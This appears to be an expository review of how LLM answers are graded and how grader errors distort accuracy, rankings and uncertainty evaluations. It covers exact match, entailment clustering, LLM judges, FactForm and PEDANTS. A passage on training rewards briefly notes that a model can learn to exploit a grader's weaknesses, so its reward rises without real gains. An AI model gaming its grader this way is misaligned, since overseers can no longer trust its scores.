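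| Answers to answerable questions that failed exact match | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 888 | 599 |
| Passed equivalence | 35.5% | 41.2% |
| Passed passage support | 95.3% | 94.0% |

Most of the answers that failed the equivalence test received partial scores, usually because of a meaningful omission or addition. Like the two-way check, the equivalence test rejects such answers even when the passage supports them. The judge also didn't have the question in this test, so it may have rejected some answers that were equivalent only in context.

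The choice of test changed the ranking. Gemini led Claude 86.7 to 85.2 under exact match, but Claude led 92.8 to 91.7 when answers could earn credit for being equivalent to the reference. When they could earn credit for being supported by the passage instead, the two models were almost tied, at about 98.

The judge also accepted more than 90% of the answers to questions labeled unanswerable. Either many of those labels are wrong or the judge was too lenient. Leniency is plausible because judges without a reference tended to accept wrong answers in Chandak and colleagues' tests. Sekharan and colleagues did not check the verdicts against human labels or known wrong answers, so the 95.3% and 94.0% do not show how many answers were correct.

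### Checking facts when the reference doesn't match

Feng and colleagues' grader, FactForm, uses outside facts mainly when the references don't settle whether an answer is correct. Before grading, a language model writes Wikipedia search queries from the question alone, and a second call turns the results into a short factual note. Neither call includes the answer being graded, so that answer cannot influence the evidence. The grader then fills in a form, which a program converts into a score.

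1. Decide what the answer commits to. A reply with no substantive answer scores 0, and one with several candidates and no choice scores 0.25.
2. Compare a single answer with the references. An equivalent answer, or a more specific one that is consistent with a reference, scores 1.
3. If it doesn't match, consult the note. The answer scores 1 if the note supports it and 0 if the note contradicts it.
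4. If the note doesn't settle the question, give 0.85 to a vaguer answer and 0.6 to an incomplete one. For a different answer, the grader relies on its own knowledge and gives 0.75 for correct, 0.5 for unsure and 0 for incorrect.
5. If a single answer includes a false statement about the very thing the question asks, multiply its score by 0.25.

The grader also estimates the probability h that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer. The final score is 0.9B + 0.1h, where B is the score from the form.

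"Columbus" differs from every reference in the Ohio list, but the note supports it, so it scores 1.00. "Cleveland" would match the list and get full marks at the second step, unless the check for false statements caught the mistake. FactForm therefore does much more to correct false rejections than to prevent false acceptances caused by a wrong reference.

Feng and colleagues developed the form on 624 answers and finalized it before testing it on 998 new ones. Annotators labelled 400 of the new answers by looking up the facts, and judged 272 correct and 112 incorrect. The researchers weighted the results to represent the full sample. The table compares FactForm with the binary prompt from their comparison of reply formats. The balanced error is the average of the error rates on correct and incorrect answers.

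| Grader | Error on right answers | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|
| FactForm | 0.082 | 0.077 |
| FactForm without the note | 0.115 | 0.087 |
| Binary verdict, references and note | 0.184 | 0.095 |
| Binary verdict, references only | 0.198 | 0.112 |

The note helped both graders, but FactForm did better than the reference-only verdict even without it. This may be partly because FactForm lets the grading model use its own knowledge when the references don't match. FactForm was also more lenient towards wrong answers, with an error of 0.073 on them compared with 0.027 for the reference-only verdict.

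FactForm's advantage came from answers Wang and colleagues' labellers marked incorrect. On those, its balanced error was 0.156, while the three reference-based judges had errors of at least 0.316. On answers the labellers marked correct, the binary judge did better, with an error of 0.192 compared with FactForm's 0.244. Matching is therefore hard to beat when references are complete and current. With GPT-6.1 Terra as the grading model, FactForm's balanced error was no lower than the reference-based judges' on the answers they all scored.

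FactForm also seems too harsh in giving low scores to answers that list several candidates. Annotators judged about 69% of such answers correct, perhaps because some listed more than one right answer. The note can mislead the grader too. One note described a gale as spanning forces 8 and 9 on the Beaufort scale, so FactForm accepted "9" when the right answer was 8.

### Choosing how to state confidence

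Feng and colleagues built FactForm after finding that reference errors could affect whether developers use a model's raw confidence or adjust it to fit graded examples. Raw confidence is the probability the model outputs that its answer is right. Developers often choose the version with the lowest Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and a label of 1 for right or 0 for wrong.

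In the pilot study, the researchers used exact-match labels to fit and choose the confidence adjustments, then tested them on 141 other answers. Compared with raw confidence, the chosen adjustments lowered the Brier score, where lower is better, by 0.239 under exact match but raised it by 0.103 under human labels (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166). Exact match had rejected 48 of the 115 right answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones, so well-founded confidence looked excessive and adjustments that reduced it scored better.

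One right answer had a raw confidence of 1.00 and an adjusted confidence of 0.72. With the correct label of 1, the squared errors are 0 and 0.08, so raw confidence is better. Exact match labelled the answer 0, which changes the errors to 1 and 0.52 and favours the adjustment. If both versions had given the answer the same confidence, the wrong label would not have affected the comparison. A grader's average error is therefore not enough to tell whether using that grader will lead to the wrong choice between raw and adjusted confidence, because the choice also depends on which answers the grader mislabels.

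If a system had given only answers with at least 0.8 confidence, the chosen versions would have withheld 57.4 more right answers per 100 than raw confidence, but only 7.8 more wrong ones. In a second study with new questions, the choice made with exact-match labels was again worse when judged by human labels, but the difference was only 0.017 and could have been chance.

FactForm's scores led to the best choice of confidence rule in both studies, but its developers had used the answers from those studies to design it. On the 998 new answers, FactForm graded more accurately but still led to the same rule as most of the other graders, and that rule was slightly worse than the best one.

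## What grading by meaning costs

FactForm needs three language-model calls to grade an answer, while exact match needs none. Two of the three calls produce a factual note that depends only on the question, so the same note can be reused for every answer to that question.

### Counting the calls

For N answers with one reference each, answer matching and a one-way entailment rule each take N calls, while the two-way check takes 2N. Rewriting the texts as statements first adds a call for each answer and each reference.

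An evaluator can save some calls by grading identical answers to a question only once. The twelve systems that Kamalloo and colleagues tested gave 3,612 answers to 301 questions, but only 1,490 of the question-answer pairs were distinct.

Clustering takes more calls because the algorithm compares each new answer with one member of each existing cluster, using one call in each direction. If all M answers mean the same thing, each answer after the first needs one comparison, which makes 2(M − 1) calls. If all of them differ, the second answer needs one comparison, the third needs two, and so on. That makes M(M − 1)/2 comparisons and M(M − 1) calls, the same as comparing every pair.

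With k clusters, the total is between k(k − 1) + 2(M − k) and k(k − 1) + 2k(M − k), depending on the order of the answers. The table applies this to ten answers.

| Clusters | Fewest calls | Most calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 18 | 34 |
| 4 | 24 | 60 |
| 10 | 90 | 90 |

On TriviaQA, Kuhn and colleagues found about two clusters per question when the model was right and about four when it was wrong. Comparing each answer with only one member per cluster therefore saved them at least a third of the 90 calls in a typical case. This method saves no calls when every answer has its own cluster, as often happens with long answers. A program that followed their printed pseudocode literally would never save any, because the pseudocode opens a new cluster for every answer.

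The two-way check fails as soon as one direction fails, so a program can skip the second call whenever the first label isn't entailment. In the worst case, where all ten answers differ, the check then takes as few as 45 calls. But the evaluator no longer learns whether a mismatched answer was more or less detailed.

### How large is the entailment classifier?

Kuhn and colleagues argue that clustering takes little compute compared with generating the answers, partly because their classifier is much smaller than the main model. They say DeBERTa-large has 1.5 billion parameters, and the 2024 paper by Farquhar and colleagues repeats the figure. But the model card on Hugging Face's *DeBERTa* page gives that number for a different version, V2 XXLarge. Microsoft's *deberta-xlarge-mnli* page lists 750 million for XLarge, the size above Large, so Large must have fewer. The newer V3 Large has 435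 million parameters, according to Hugging Face's *deberta v3 large* page, and 131 million of those only store the vocabulary.

The correction strengthens their argument, but one of their claims still seems too strong. They say that comparing a pair is much faster than generating even one token with the main model. The arithmetic a model does is roughly proportional to its number of parameters times the number of tokens it processes. If the question and two answers total 40 tokens, running a classifier with 300 million working parameters in both directions takes about as much arithmetic as generating one token with their 30-billion-parameter model. The classifier may still finish sooner, because it processes the whole input at once.

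The broader conclusion, that sorting answers takes less computation than writing them, holds for short answers. Sorting ten answers into two clusters would take about as much computation as generating 7 to 14 tokens with the main model. The conclusion can fail when a prompted language model tests entailment, as in the 2024 study's experiments with full sentences. Ten different answers could require 90 prompts of perhaps 100 tokens each, or 9,000 tokens of input, to sort about 200 tokens of answers.

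### What a call costs

*PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) measured the time and money needed to grade 10,000 short answers. The RoBERTa classifier in the table is a small model trained on the human ratings that Bulian and colleagues collected, and Prometheus 2 is an open language model trained to evaluate other models' output. Both ran on a single graphics processor (GPU).

| Grader | Minutes | Disk space | API charge |
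|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match or token F1 | 0.05 | none | none |
| PEDANTS | 1 | 5 MB | none |
| RoBERTa classifier | 5 | 499 MB | none |
| GPT-4 | 140 | unknown | $120 |
| Prometheus 2 | 1,123 | 12 GB | none |

These differences add up when an evaluator grades repeatedly during training. Li and colleagues give the example of training three models for three rounds each and grading 10,000 answers after every round. Grading with GPT-4 would take 21 hours and cost about $1,000, and Prometheus 2 would occupy the GPU for a week.

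The GPT-4 price is from 2024, and token prices change often, so a formula is a better guide to current costs. If a matching prompt has 400 tokens and the matcher writes 200 tokens of reasoning before its verdict, grading 10,000 answers costs 4a + 2b dollars, where a and b are the dollar prices of a million input and output tokens.

The next table assumes prices of $0.10 and $0.40 per million tokens for a small open model, $3 and $15 for a large one, and $1 an hour for a GPU. An evaluator should replace these with current prices. The classifier's time is a rough estimate, scaled up from RoBERTa's five minutes because DeBERTa V3 large has about 3.5 times as many parameters and has to run in both directions.

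| Grader | Use for 10,000 answers | Cost at the assumed prices |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifier, both directions | 35 GPU minutes | $0.60 |
| Small model, verdict only | 4 million input tokens | $0.40 |
| Small model with reasoning | 4 million input, 2 million output | $1.20 |
| Large model, verdict only | 4 million input tokens | $12 |
| Large model with reasoning | 4 million input, 2 million output | $42 |

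At these prices, a classifier or a small language model costs about a dollar or less, so the choice between them should depend on accuracy. A large model costs 30 to 35 times as much as a small one, which is affordable for a single benchmark run but not for grading inside a training loop.

### Matching can cost less than multiple choice

Chandak and colleagues compared the cost of evaluating 17 models on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro by multiple choice and by answer matching, including generating the answers. Answer matching with DeepSeek v3 cost no more than multiple choice, and with the cheaper Llama 4 Scout it cost less.

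Multiple choice needs no matcher, but all 17 models wrote longer responses on both benchmarks when they saw the options. They typically tried to solve the problem first. If their result wasn't among the options, they tried again or went through the options one by one. In one example, Gemma 3 27B calculated an entropy change of about 2.9 J/K both with and without options. With options, it then looked for the closest one and chose 3.2 J/K. The reference answer was 0, so the extra text did not improve the answer.

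Matching added little to the cost of evaluation because most of the cost came from generating the answers. A model could write up to 16,384 tokens per question, while the matcher read only the final answer. Chandak and colleagues expect the matcher's share to stay small as models spend more computation on reasoning, since checking an answer against a reference is easier than solving the problem.

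The saving is relative to multiple choice. Matching would add to the cost for an evaluator who already has free-form answers and grades them with a string rule. For short factual questions answered without reasoning, a 400-token matching prompt could also cost more than generating the answer.

### Using a string match first

A common way to make fewer language-model calls is to accept exact matches immediately and send only the remaining answers to the model. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) graded answers on seven question-answering benchmarks this way in *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents*, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the language model.

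Staging runs exact match first and grades only the failures by meaning, so the share of calls it saves equals the share of answers that match exactly. It saves least on conversational replies, which rarely match exactly and so most need a test of meaning. In tests by Kamalloo and colleagues, zero-shot InstructGPT matched exactly on 12.6% of questions, so staging would have saved only about an eighth of the calls. In *SAGE-QA*, Claude Opus 4.6 failed exact match on 888 of roughly 5,000 answerable SQuAD questions, so staging would have saved about four-fifths.

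The second grader can't correct an answer that the first stage has already accepted. With exact match, this rarely matters. In *SanSi*, for example, staging would have changed none of the language-model grader's verdicts. Two kinds of error can still get through:

- If the reference is wrong or outdated, an answer that repeats it passes without further checks, as "Cleveland" would for the largest city in Ohio. This defeats the purpose of a grader that checks facts.
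- The standard clean-up removes punctuation, including decimal points and minus signs. It turns "1.5" into "15" and "-5" into "5", so the first stage can accept a wrong number. Numerical answers need a clean-up that keeps these characters.

A first stage that accepts any reply containing the reference answer would save more calls on long replies, but it would also accept "not Paris" and "Paris or Lyon" without further checking. Using an entailment classifier as the first stage has a similar problem. The one that Balamurali and Cheng tested accepted about 9% of wrong answers on DIVER-QA, and a second grader would never see those answers.

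A first stage that also rejects answers can reject correct ones. If it rejected every answer that shares no words with the reference, "Poland" could never match "the early Polish state". The safest design uses the string rule only to accept answers.

### Small matchers

Saparina and Lapata used Qwen3 4B as their judge after comparing it with a 235-billion-parameter model from the same family. In preliminary tests on several evaluation sets, the two models' accuracy differed by 1.4% on average. Where they disagreed, the small model was usually stricter, rejecting rewordings that were less obvious. It may therefore understate the accuracy of models that word their answers unusually.

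The saving in computation is smaller than the difference in model size. The larger model has about 59 times as many parameters as the 4B model, but it uses only 22 billion of them for each token, so it needs about 5.5 times as much arithmetic. It still has to keep all 235 billion in memory, which makes it much harder to run on an evaluator's own hardware.

Chandak and colleagues, whose small matchers also did well, stress that this is recent and that older models were poor matchers.

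Some small models are unsuitable, however. On DIVER-QA, Llama 3.1 8B agreed with people on only 56.2% of answers. Its reported scores imply that it accepted about 63% of both the right and the wrong answers, so its verdicts had almost no relation to whether an answer was right. The entailment classifier with a substring flag did about as well as GPT-4o on the same answers, with less than 1/400 as many active parameters if GPT-4o has the 200 billion that Balamurali and Cheng assume.

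### PEDANTS and other trained graders

PEDANTS is much smaller than any of these models and runs on an ordinary processor. Li and colleagues based it on the rules of trivia competitions, where judges have long had to decide which variants of an answer to accept.

1. One classifier predicts the type of question, such as "who", "when" or "where".
2. Another predicts which of seven rules apply. One rule allows common aliases, for instance, and another requires exact dates and numbers.
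3. The program calculates token precision, recall and F1, and represents the words of the question, reference and answer as weighted counts.
4. A logistic regression combines all of this into a verdict.

PEDANTS can give different verdicts to answers with the same overlap score because it also uses the question type and the rules. "Joseph Biden" has a token F1 of 0.5 against "Joe Biden", and PEDANTS should accept it as an alias. "2021" also scores 0.5 against "Jan 20, 2021", but PEDANTS should reject it because the question asks when Biden became president.

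Li and colleagues trained PEDANTS on 9,090 pairs from Bulian and colleagues and 3,989 examples written mostly by GPT-4. They tested it on eight datasets with human judgments. It agreed with people about as well as GPT-4 and the RoBERTa classifier did, and its agreement varied less between datasets than that of exact match or token F1. It did better than RoBERTa on short answers and worse on long ones. On four of the six datasets with answers from several models, it ranked every pair of models in the same order as people did.

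PEDANTS has little information about words outside its training data, so it may fail to match near-synonyms such as "cold" and "chilly". In those cases it works much like a word-overlap score. RoBERTa sometimes accepts related words with different meanings, such as "king" for "queen" or "left" for "right". GPT-4 was the most reliable grader overall, but it sometimes accepted answers that were not precise enough, such as "2018" for "March 25, 2018" when the question asked for a date.

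Training a model specifically for grading doesn't guarantee a better grader. Prometheus 2 was the slowest grader tested, yet it often rejected "No." when the reference was "No". Li and colleagues attribute this to its training on long reference answers. But on the datasets with longer answers, Prometheus 2 agreed with people more often than exact match did, so a trained grader should be tested on answers like the ones it will grade.

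### When a hosted grader changes

If a provider updates or withdraws a hosted model, nobody can reproduce the old grades exactly. New results may then differ from old ones even if the systems being tested have not changed. Li and colleagues raise this problem with GPT-4, along with its slow responses and blocked access in some countries.

Chandak and colleagues consider the problem much less serious now that models with downloadable weights are good matchers, because an evaluator can keep a copy of the weights and use the same matcher for years. They recommend choosing one matcher for a benchmark and keeping it, and suggest Llama 4 Scout because it is cheap and its grades agreed well with people's. They also ran their matchers at a temperature of zero to reduce random variation.

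If a benchmark's maintainers have to change its grader, they need to regrade the old answers with the new grader. They can only do this if someone saved the answers as well as the scores. Saving the answers costs almost nothing, but generating them again can cost far more than grading them.

### Paying for human labels

An evaluator needs some human labels to check whether the grader works on a new task. Li and colleagues paid annotators $15 an hour and expected 300 judgments in that time, or 5 cents each. GPT-4 cost 1.2 cents per answer in the same study, so people were only about four times as expensive. Quality was a bigger problem than price. On 6,626 answers judged by two annotators each, the annotators disagreed 12.1% of the time, and the researchers had to settle those cases themselves.

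Expert questions take much longer to grade. At the pace Chandak and colleagues report, their two human graders needed roughly 60 hours in total for MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, not counting any time spent discussing disagreements.

A few hundred labels are enough to measure overall agreement. With 300 labels and 95% agreement, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points. The false acceptance rate is harder to measure because it depends only on the wrong answers. If 27% of the 300 answers are wrong, as on DIVER-QA, the rate is estimated from only 81 answers, and a measured rate of 10% would have a standard error of 3.3 points.

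Li and colleagues had their annotators label only answers that failed exact match, which spared them many easy cases. An evaluator who uses a string match as the first stage should still label a small sample of the answers the match accepts, since no later stage will check them.

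## How grader errors change the result of an evaluation

A human-labelled sample gives two rates for a grader: the share s of right answers that it accepts and the share f of wrong answers that it accepts. Suppose a fraction p of a model's answers are right. The grader accepts ps of the total correctly and (1 − p)f by mistake, so measured accuracy is

q = ps + (1 − p)f.

False rejections lower the score by p(1 − s), and false acceptances raise it by (1 − p)f. The two cancel when p = f/(f + 1 − s). The score is too high below that accuracy and too low above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a grader with s = 0.9 and f = 0.3, which overstates any accuracy below 75% and understates any above it.

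Graders that compare answers with a reference usually understate the accuracy of good models. On DIVER-QA, the entailment classifier with the substring flag rejected 17% of right answers and accepted 12% of wrong ones. These errors would cancel if 41% of the answers were right. About 73% were right, so these error rates give a measured accuracy of only 64%.

### Correcting a score

Solving the formula for p gives the corrected accuracy:

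p = (q − f)/(s − f).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. The correction assumes that the human labels are correct, that s is greater than f, and that both rates are the same for the labelled answers as for the answers being scored.

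Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the labelled sample and the test set have different proportions of right answers, provided that s and f are the same in both. But these rates often depend on answer length or the kind of question. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated both rates from 164 labelled pairs and used them to correct a classifier's results on 65,704 pairs. One type of pair was missing from the labelled sample. The paper assumes that the same rates apply to that type, an assumption it calls plausible but untested.

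Correction also makes a score noisier, because it divides every sampling error by s − f. With n graded answers and a labelled sample of m₁ right and m₀ wrong answers, the variance of the corrected accuracy is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)².

Lee and colleagues simulated their example grader with 1,000 graded and 200 labelled answers. The usual 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except near the point where the errors cancel. The interval around the corrected score contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

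### How a ranking can reverse

If a grader has the same s and f for two models, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by s − f. The gap shrinks, but the better model stays ahead. The order can change only if the error rates differ between the models, which may happen when one model writes longer answers.

| Model | True accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Measured accuracy |
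|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose | 70% | 85% | 5% | 61.0% |
| Terse | 65% | 98% | 5% | 65.5% |

The verbose model's true accuracy is five points higher than the other model's, but its measured score is 4.5 points lower. With the other rates fixed, the ranking reverses whenever the grader accepts less than about 91% of the verbose model's right answers. Correcting each score with that model's own error rates recovers the true accuracies, 70% for the verbose model and 65% for the other. If both scores are instead corrected with the average acceptance rate for right answers, s = 0.915, the results are 64.7% and 69.9%. This puts the verbose model 5.2 points behind, a larger error than with no correction.

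Real graders can differ this much between models. For *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, an annotator labelled 900 answers for factual correctness. The answers came from Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, which each answered the same 300 questions. Seven language models then graded the answers. With one prompt, they were told to judge whether the reference supported the answer, which counts true extra detail as an error. With another, they were told to fail only answers that contradicted the reference or made a false claim. The accuracies below are calculated from the error counts in the paper.

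| Grader | Gemma | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 62.0% | 55.3% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, support prompt | 42.7% | 33.0% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5-mini, correctness prompt | 65.3% | 57.3% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, correctness prompt | 64.3% | 55.7% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, correctness prompt | 67.3% | 53.0% | 55.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, correctness prompt | 77.7% | 79.3% | 87.3% |

As a grader, Llama-3-8B reversed the entire ranking. It accepted 76% of Mistral's wrong answers but 51% of Gemma's. With the correctness prompt, all three small graders in the study ranked Mistral above Llama. The four larger commercial graders kept the right order with both prompts, but some distorted the gaps between scores. With the correctness prompt, GPT-5-mini rejected 22% of Mistral's right answers and 6% of Gemma's, which widened the gap between those models from 13 points to 19. Correcting every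 score with error rates pooled over the three models would widen it further, to 26 points.

Mistral's answers were longer, and length probably explains much of the difference. When the researchers removed the extra material from answers graded with the support prompt, the false rejection rate fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case in the biology questions of MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but it scored 12.7 points lower when Mistral Large graded the answers. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind. Correcting each model's score separately put it 0.2 points behind, with an interval from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead.

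The grader's s − f was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma, so it could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Good matchers do far better, and even the entailment grader on DIVER-QA had an s − f of about 0.71.

When the labelled sample comes from the model under test, an evaluator can use prediction-powered inference instead. It starts from the accuracy h that people found in the sample and adjusts it:

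p ≈ h + λ(q − qₕ).

Here q is the grader's acceptance rate on all answers, qₕ is its rate on the labelled sample, and λ is a weight chosen to minimize the variance. If the grader is poor, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. Fiedler found this method the most dependable of those tested, though it needs a representative sample for every model. On the biology questions, it correctly identified the better model but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that did not contain the true gap.

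### When grades serve as labels for uncertainty measures

Studies of uncertainty measures usually rely on a grader to decide which answers are wrong, so the grader's errors affect their results too. The table shows how Kuhn and colleagues' results changed with the string rule used for grading.

| Dataset | Rule for a correct answer | Accuracy | AUROC of semantic entropy | AUROC of length-adjusted entropy |
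|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | ROUGE-L above 0.3 | 50.6% | 0.828 | 0.802 |
| TriviaQA | ROUGE-L above 0.5 | 45.6% | 0.835 | 0.810 |
| TriviaQA | Exact match | 39.4% | 0.828 | 0.808 |
| CoQA | ROUGE-L above 0.3 | 82.4% | 0.767 | 0.753 |
| CoQA | ROUGE-L above 0.5 | 76.6% | 0.738 | 0.729 |
| CoQA | Exact match | 64.6% | 0.675 | 0.673 |

On CoQA, exact match lowered the AUROCs of both semantic entropy and length-adjusted entropy, and it cut semantic entropy's lead from 1.4 points to 0.2. A researcher who used only exact match there would have found almost no benefit from clustering.

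Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out when such errors are harmless. Let a be the share of accepted answers that are right, and b the share of rejected answers that are wrong. Suppose that, among right answers and among wrong ones, the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty score. Their result then simplifies to

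measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1)(true AUROC − 0.5).

For the verbose model above, a is 0.975 and b is 0.731, so a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.71. The same factor applies to every uncertainty measure, so their ranking doesn't change.

The formula also helps to interpret the stable AUROC on TriviaQA. If the labels from the 0.3 threshold were correct, and exact match had rejected more right answers regardless of their entropy, the AUROC would have fallen from 0.83 to about 0.77. It didn't fall, so the answers that only exact match rejected must have had higher entropy than those both methods accepted. Some were probably wrong answers that ROUGE-L had accepted. Others may have been right answers in unusual wording, which could raise their entropy as well as cause a mismatch. A stable AUROC is therefore not good evidence that the labels are correct.

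### Errors that the grader and the measure share

If the grader tends to reject the same right answers that an uncertainty measure marks as uncertain, the measure looks better than it is. The best-documented cause is answer length. For example, when every answer contains its one-word reference answer, token F1 depends only on the answer's length, so counting words would predict the grader's verdicts perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, even if every answer were right.

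Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty measures against seven graders, on four datasets and four models, with answer length as a baseline. Length did well when the grader used word overlap or embeddings, but came last when the grader was a language model or AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts agree. Those two graders also agreed most closely with the human labels on 450 answers, each labeled four times. Measures based on the probability of the whole answer are also affected by its length.

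*The Illusion of Progress* replaced ROUGE-L with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, which changed both the scores and the ranking of methods. For Mistral's answers to NQ-open, eRank, which measures how many dimensions a model's internal activations occupy, had the highest AUROC under ROUGE-L, 0.925. Under GPT-4o-mini, its AUROC fell to 0.678. Semantic entropy fell from 0.836 to 0.729 but moved from fourth place to first. Across Mistral's answers, eRank had a correlation of 0.80 with answer length, compared with 0.63 for semantic entropy.

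The researchers also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without adding any information. Under ROUGE-L, four repetitions raised an AUROC on NQ-open from 0.852 to 0.964.

GPT-4o-mini also made errors. In a hand check of 200 answers, about a quarter of those it marked wrong were correct. The researchers had deliberately included many answers that the two graders disagreed on, so its usual error rate was probably lower. The new AUROCs are better estimates than the old ones but are still inexact.

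A language-model grader can share errors with a measure in other ways, especially if the same model is used for both. Suppose one model tests entailment for semantic entropy and also grades the answers, but can't distinguish the drug targets KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D. It puts both in one cluster, which gives a low entropy, and then accepts the wrong one as correct. The low entropy now coincides with an answer marked correct, which raises the AUROC. A grader that could distinguish the two targets would have marked the answer wrong, and the low entropy would have counted against the measure.

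The risk also arises when researchers train a measure on a grader's labels. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* trains probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict whether a forecast is correct. A language-model matcher supplies the labels for both training and testing. A probe could therefore learn some of the matcher's mistakes and be scored as correct for predicting them. The effect is probably small, because short forecast answers are easy to match, but only a hand-labelled test set could confirm this.

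Models that grade their own answers don't always favour themselves. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Llama-3-8B accepted 63% of its own wrong answers with the correctness prompt, which was between its rates for Gemma's and Mistral's wrong answers. Gemma-2-9B accepted 33% of its own wrong answers, 28% of Llama's and 40% of Mistral's. But Llama's leniency still raised its own measured accuracy by 24 points.

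False rejections can also make well-founded confidence look excessive, as they did in the pilot study by Feng and colleagues.

### When the grade is a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model might receive a reward of 1 for each answer the grader accepts and 0 for each one it rejects, and training then makes rewarded answers more likely. On average, a right answer earns s − f more than a wrong one. With s = 0.85 and f = 0.05, the difference is 0.80, compared with 1 for a perfect grader. If the errors are random, training still favours right answers, but the signal is weaker.

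Grader errors still give individual answers the wrong reward. Many training methods sample several answers to a question and compare each reward with the group's average. Suppose four of eight answers are right, but the grader rejects one of them and accepts one wrong answer. The average reward is 0.5. The four accepted answers, including the wrong one, are each half a point above average, so training reinforces them equally. The rejected right answer is half a point below average and becomes less likely. If the grader rejects all eight, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from that question.

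Systematic errors also change how the model writes. If the grader accepts 98% of terse correct answers but only 85% of verbose correct ones, a model can get more reward by being brief, without learning any new facts. The brevity may be harmless or even welcome, but an evaluator could mistake the higher reward for better knowledge.

Another method uses the grader as a filter and trains the model only on accepted answers. False rejections discard correct answers, and false acceptances put wrong answers into the training data. The share of wrong answers in that data is (1 − p)f/q, so it depends heavily on how hard the questions are. The table uses s = 0.85 and f = 0.05.

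| Share of answers that are right | Share the grader accepts | Wrong answers among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 61% | 2.5% |
| 30% | 29% | 12% |
| 10% | 13% | 35% |

A grader that works well on easy questions can therefore produce poor training data on hard ones, where good examples are scarcest. In this setting it makes sense to use a stricter grader, even if it rejects more correct answers, and to sample more answers to replace the ones it discards.

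How much grader error is tolerable depends on the task, and Saparina and Lapata found even token F1 good enough as a reward. A model in training can also learn to exploit a grader's weaknesses, so its reward may keep rising after its true accuracy has stopped improving.

### Validating a grader

The following procedure measures a grader's errors and carries them through to the final comparison.

1. Decide whether "correct" means that an answer matches the reference or that it is factually right. Give the same definition to the grader and to the human labellers. With GPT-5-mini grading Mistral's answers, switching from the support prompt to the correctness prompt raised Cohen's κ with the human labels from 0.19 to 0.63.
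2. Draw a random sample of answers from each model, using the same questions for all of them. Include answers that a string match has already accepted. Hide the grader's verdict and the model's name from the labellers.
3. Have a second person label part of the sample independently. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, two annotators labelled 300 of the 900 answers and reached a κ of 0.81.
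4. Calculate s and f for each model, with intervals. For GPT-5-mini with the correctness prompt, s was 94% on Gemma's answers and 78% on Mistral's. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 8 to 23 points, so a shared correction would be a mistake.
5. Correct each model's score with its own rates, or use prediction-powered inference. Report the raw scores as well.
6. Calculate an interval for the gap between the models. A simple way is the bootstrap, which draws questions at random with replacement, repeats the whole calculation each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results. Each drawn question should bring along all its answers and labels, because answers to the same question are not independent.

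The graders' rates for two models may still differ when the interval for the difference in s or f includes zero. On MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions, Fiedler found no clear difference in s − f between the two models. But with Mistral Large as the grader, a shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, when the true accuracies were only 0.3 points apart. The interval for the corrected gap excluded zero.

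The number of labels needed depends on the size of the gap between the models. Suppose an evaluator grades 10,000 answers from the verbose model and 10,000 from the terse one, and labels 300 of each. The variance formula gives an interval of about ±5.2 points for the five-point gap, so the ranking is uncertain. With 600 labels per model, the interval narrows to ±3.9 points, which is enough to tell the models apart. Using only the human verdicts on 300 answers per model would give ±7.5 points.

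Correction doesn't always improve on the human labels this much. Lee and colleagues' analysis implies that a grader equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be correct at least 85% of the time to help at all, even with unlimited graded answers. The threshold is higher when the model's true accuracy is far from 50%. If the grader falls below the threshold, reporting the human results alone is better.

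In a study of uncertainty measures, the evaluator should also calculate AUROC on the human-labelled answers. Comparing the uncertainty scores of correct answers that the grader rejected with those of correct answers it accepted shows whether the grader and the measure share errors. During training, the evaluator needs new human labels from time to time, because the model's answers change and the grader's error rates can change with them.
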